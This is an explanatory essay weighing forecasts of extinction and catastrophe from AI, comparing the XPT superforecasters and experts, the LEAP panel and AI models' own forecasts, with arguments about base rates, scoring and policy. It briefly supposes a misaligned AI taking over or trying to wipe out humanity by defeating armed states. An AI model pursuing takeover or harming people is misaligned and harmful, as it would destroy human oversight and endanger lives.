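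The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that survivorship biases the historical record. One reason to doubt the claim is that survival is more likely in a safe world. If a species has a 90% chance of lasting this long in a safe world and a 10% chance in a dangerous one, survivors in both will see a record without extinction, but a species is nine times as likely to survive in the safe one. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence that their world is safe. This dispute matters little for AI, because people have lived with capable AI for only a few years, which is too short a time to be reassuring even if the record is unbiased.

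Good outcomes also lack a precedent, since nobody has lived safely alongside machines more capable than people in most respects. If being unprecedented made an outcome improbable, safety and disaster would both be improbable, yet one of them has to happen once such machines exist. A sceptic can answer that safety is the default because people have survived every change so far, but this again assumes that the record of survival applies to machines of this kind.

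The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander quotes, argues that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, and that extinction from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future". Alexander replies by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, but that wouldn't mean there was only a 1% chance of their killing us, because the hundred possibilities needn't be equally likely.

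Alexander's own rule, to say 50% when totally ignorant, has a similar weakness. Someone equally ignorant about three rival causes of extinction can't give each a 50% chance of being the one that causes it. He doesn't apply the rule to AI, because he says he has thought about that question a lot, and he puts the chance of extinction at 33%.

### How sure can a low estimate be?

A report may calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, but the calculation could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the disaster as X and the soundness of the argument as A. The overall probability is then

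P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, the chance of disaster is one in a billion if the report's argument is sound. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. The authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

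The physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself, even if its conclusion is right.

The objection weakens as the estimate rises, because allowing for error changes larger estimates proportionally less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning is badly wrong and that, if it is, the AI experts' medians are correct. The estimate for 2030 would rise from one in a million to about 21 in a million, but the estimate for 2100 would rise only from 0.38% to about 0.64%. Allowing for error therefore can't by itself close the gap with the experts' 3%. Some forecasters may also have made this allowance already, since FRI asked for their overall beliefs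 rather than the output of a particular model.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, an error is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any alternative is higher. They also note that independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one. The XPT teams gave several different arguments for low forecasts, but 88 superforecasters who share an intuition about base rates don't each add an independent argument.

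Of 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, seven were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. No finite record without an extinction can justify a probability of zero, since in Laplace's formula a longer record lowers the probability but never brings it to zero. Some of these participants may have meant only that the risk was negligible. The zeros don't explain the low median, because the median depends on the order of the answers and would stay the same if each zero were changed to one in a million.

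Someone can also avoid saying the probability is zero and still act as though it were. Scott Alexander describes a security guard who learns that noises at night are almost always the wind, and stops checking them. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often. If the guard's job is to catch the rare robber, his accuracy is no evidence that he can do it.

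The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that such rules are often worth having. A guard who remembers that noises are usually the wind wastes less time, and can still drop the rule after hearing something being smashed. Mowshowitz adds that a forecaster who always predicts no change won't have the best record, because some surprises do happen and proper scoring penalizes anyone who gave them almost no chance. Such scoring works for questions with many chances to be wrong, but an extinction happens only once and leaves nobody to score it, so forecasters have to learn from smaller surprises. The superforecasters were willing to do this at least hypothetically, since they gave higher estimates when FRI told them to assume that AGI had arrived.

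### Should anyone use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think the lack of precedent undermines the low estimates as well as the high ones. A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases or a well-tested theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is available for AI extinction. Insurers can use past accidents because next year's drivers will be much like last year's, but there is no comparable record of superintelligent machines being built.

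Astronomers can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid impact even though it has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable way to estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence from chatbots' mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without past cases or a theory, a probability is a guess, and that a good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone is good at guessing about AI.

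The tournament's median forecasts don't show most of the disagreement among participants. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Across all participants, forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people could accept, and that some forecasters' estimate of 3% isn't one. They therefore oppose restricting AI development based on such estimates, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

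They suspect, however, that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. They leave aside reasons the risk might be underestimated because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But who has to justify a policy doesn't affect how accurate the low estimates are.

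A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why, if the risk is so uncertain, policies should have to make sense if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can estimate it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of AI extinction but have drawbacks that people consider as bad as losing a million lives. With eight billion people alive, the rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.125%. Anyone who rejects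 it on those terms is acting as if the risk is lower, even if they refuse to give a number.

That example also shows that a decision may need little precision, since the rule is worth adopting whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. But the rule would not be worth adopting at 0.026%, the result of applying Laplace's formula to the whole of human existence. The calculation also depends on the claim that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, which is at least as hard to check as the risk itself.

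Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a forecast of AI extinction already includes guesses about what people will do. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on keeping their systems under control as part of making a usable product. A forecast of 0.38% could mean that AI isn't very dangerous, or that it is very dangerous and people will take great care. In the second case, people who took less care because the forecast was low could raise the risk above 0.38%.

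In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and journalist Tim Harford doubts that exchanging probability estimates is a good way to begin discussing what to do. He describes a computer company whose planners forecast world demand for processing power but didn't ask what kinds of machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have shown them that customers were about to want laptops and games consoles instead of mainframes.

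## Does a good forecasting record show whose estimate to trust?

The case for deferring to the superforecasters starts with their record. They had already outscored almost everyone else in a large forecasting study, and the AI specialists have no comparable record. In the XPT they had months to consider the specialists' arguments and still gave a median estimate of 0.38%. The specialists may also be biased, because people who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. Someone with no time to study the question might therefore do best to adopt the superforecasters' estimate.

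The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust their low estimates of AI extinction risk only if their skill carries over from forecasts about next year to forecasts about 2100, from elections and prices to a fast-changing technology, and from fairly common events to one that has never happened.

### Forecasts over decades

Nobody has yet scored superforecasters on forecasts made decades ahead, since Tetlock and his collaborators only began identifying them in the 2010s. Evidence about anyone else's long-range forecasts is also scarce. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments are anecdotal, with optimists listing old predictions that came true and pessimists listing failures. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result.

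In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored old forecasts instead of waiting for new ones to resolve. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

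On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a formula that used the true rate at which the listed countries acquired nuclear weapons, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the two groups did about the same, with 0.097 for the specialists and 0.092 for the others.

So some long-range forecasting is possible, but the study gives no reason to prefer generalists, since only specialists had a clear advantage. The specialists overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but by less than the others did, which counts against the idea that experts are especially prone to exaggerate the dangers they study. All of this evidence is weak, because the groups were tiny and spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give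 forecasters a fair chance. Even the 25-year forecasts covered only about a third of the time from 2022 to 2100.

### Forecasts about AI

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviewed the evidence on whether good generalist forecasters beat specialists in the specialists' own field, and found little data and no clear answer. An AI that tried to wipe out humanity would have to defeat armed states, which a geopolitical forecaster may understand better than a programmer does. But anyone who follows the news picks up a working knowledge of geopolitics, whereas in 2022 people could learn very little from the news about how AI systems work.

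The XPT itself now provides some evidence. FRI counts 172 separate questions in the tournament, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
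| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A result favours the group that gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the Olympiad result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1, but they largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting them as a single surprise of average size gives about 3 to 1.

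Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting progress in their own field.

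Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would put the chance of AI extinction at zero for every date, and nobody would defer to it on that. Forecasters can evidently score well on these 38 questions without any insight into rare disasters.

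FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This weakens the case for deferring to either side, because someone who ignored the labels "expert" and "superforecaster" and relied only on the most accurate participants would still not know whether to choose a low estimate or a high one.

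Forecasters with good records can disagree about the risk from AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an unusually strong record, was more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. Its forecasters had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, though a takeover need not mean extinction. The commenter admitted to having only a handful of examples, and that ties between forecasters and people worried about AI might explain the difference.

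Underestimating AI progress is a different mistake from underestimating the risk of extinction. The superforecasters gave low forecasts partly because they thought that people in remote places would be hard to kill and that governments would probably step in, and an AI's mathematics results have little bearing on either. Judging by their answers when FRI told them to suppose that AGI had arrived, being wrong about timing should roughly quadruple their estimate, leaving it still well below the experts' 3%. But people who thought AI was mostly hype had little reason to think hard about what a very capable system might do, so their estimates for that case deserve less trust.

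### Events that hardly ever happen

Suppose someone finds the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally credible, and 2100 arrives without AI having caused extinction. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so survival favours the superforecasters by 1.027 to 1 and raises this person's confidence in them from 50% to 50.7%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour would take about 112 independent questions of the same kind, with no catastrophe in any of them. On extinction by 2030, where the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, survival favours the superforecasters by only 1.0002 to 1.

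The Olympiad question was somewhat lopsided in the same way. An AI reached gold level by 2025, which favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1. If none had, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1. People who give low probabilities often do slightly better than those who give higher ones, but occasionally do much worse.

Tetlock and colleagues show how a single event can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 they had also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and the others 13%. Nobody used them, so the specialists got the better average score over ten and 25 years, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73, even though their judgement would have been the same. Neither outcome would prove that 5% was too low or 13%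 too high.

They recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions, which penalises a forecast *p* by −ln *p* if the event happens. If extinction occurred, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would receive penalties of 5.6 and 3.5. Their Brier penalties would be much closer, at 0.99 and 0.94. Logarithmic scoring therefore gives forecasters more reason to avoid carelessly giving near-zero probabilities, but it can't separate the two groups as long as extinction hasn't happened.

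The long-range study didn't test whether people can tell a very small probability from a small one. Tetlock and colleagues left out subjects where less than 5% of cases changed over 25 years, apart from nuclear war. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, with instructions to round down to zero if that was closer, and 65% of the answers were zero. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been entered as zero. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

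### Skill at predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, can be calculated without waiting for 2100. In the XPT, the people who scored best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. According to Hadshar's post, the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

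There is some reason to take reciprocal scoring seriously, since it worked as well as paying for accuracy in a short-run experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021). Hadshar cites evidence that people who are better at predicting other forecasters' estimates also forecast more accurately over short periods, but says it is unclear whether this holds over long ones.

The link between high scores and low estimates could also arise without any knowledge of AI. People may assume that others think as they do. If so, someone who believes the risk is 0.3% will miss the superforecasters' median by 0.08 percentage points and the experts' by 2.7, while someone who believes it is 10% will miss by about 9.6 and 7. The second person gets the worse score whatever the true risk is. Something like this seems to have happened, since Karger and colleagues report in their peer-reviewed paper on the tournament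 that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Superforecasters may also find one another easy to predict because they work in similar ways, which would raise their scores without making their shared view correct.

In their 2022 proposal for the method, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and advise treating the scores warily, giving them credit only when they prove useful, for instance in predicting facts that people can check. So far, checkable results haven't supported the lower estimates, since accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had no clear relation to participants' views of the long-run risk.

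### Forecasts of AI progress up to late 2026

FRI now regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and asks the public some of the same questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compares its forecasts and others with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

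One of Todd's examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most panel members expected. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

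Specialists made large mistakes too. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. LEAP's experts were much closer, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Experts evidently don't all have the same forecasting record, and a researcher who publishes at AI conferences may have thought little about how fast the whole field is moving.

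Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. The XPT's two groups disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the economy, but the lack of large effects so far hardly separates them, because so few people expected a transformation by 2026. Todd's comparison is also less systematic than FRI's. He concentrates on his own forecasts and on prominent misses, and he covers a period when progress sped up, whereas a slow period would have made the cautious forecasters look better.

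Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions and participants differ, so the change is only suggestive. But LEAP also tracked the same people over nine months, and the superforecasters' average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 rose by 0.39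 on a ten-point scale, while the experts' rose by 0.20.

One would hope for that from people whose skill lies partly in revising their views. It also means that scepticism about AI's abilities can now explain less of any remaining disagreement about the danger.

### Catastrophe forecasts from people and AI models

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the risk of catastrophe. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines catastrophe much as the XPT did, as the death of over a tenth of humanity, so these figures are comparable to the XPT's catastrophe forecasts, not to the 0.38% and 3% for extinction.

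In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that shows the median of forecasts from four leading models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and FRI repeats the exercise weekly.

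| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' estimates fall between those of the two XPT groups. FRI recruited the two panels differently, and the XPT's specialists had unusually close ties to effective altruism, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The gap between the estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios is more informative, since the same people answered both. For 2100 it is fivefold, about as wide as the gap between the XPT's two groups.

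Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Harm on that scale resembles accidents and cyberattacks that have already happened, so superforecasters have past cases to which they can apply their usual methods.

The models' figures are higher than the LEAP experts' at every date. The models' forecasting record might seem a reason to trust them, as it is for superforecasters. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

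But the AI forecasters' record has the same gap as the superforecasters'. ForecastBench can score only questions whose outcomes become known, and no number of correct election forecasts shows whether a system can tell a 2% chance of catastrophe from a 6% one. Alexander also notes that AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. About a year ago, FRI found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, meaning questions about what would follow if something else happened. The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts, in which each model's estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when it assumed faster AI progress over the next six months.

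Some of the models' success may also come from other people's forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the current market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of more than 420,000 of these forecasts, finds that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. One AI system and the superforecasters' median scored better than the price, but neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. The models have no such price for AI catastrophe, but they can find many published estimates, including the XPT's. Their estimate of 12.3% by 2100 is almost the same as the XPT experts' 12%. It may reflect a fresh assessment of the evidence, or it may come partly from the estimates that people worried about AI have been publishing for years.

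The four models' estimates for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), even though FRI chose all four because they were among the most capable available. This fivefold range is nearly as wide as the sevenfold gap between the XPT's superforecasters and experts for the same date.
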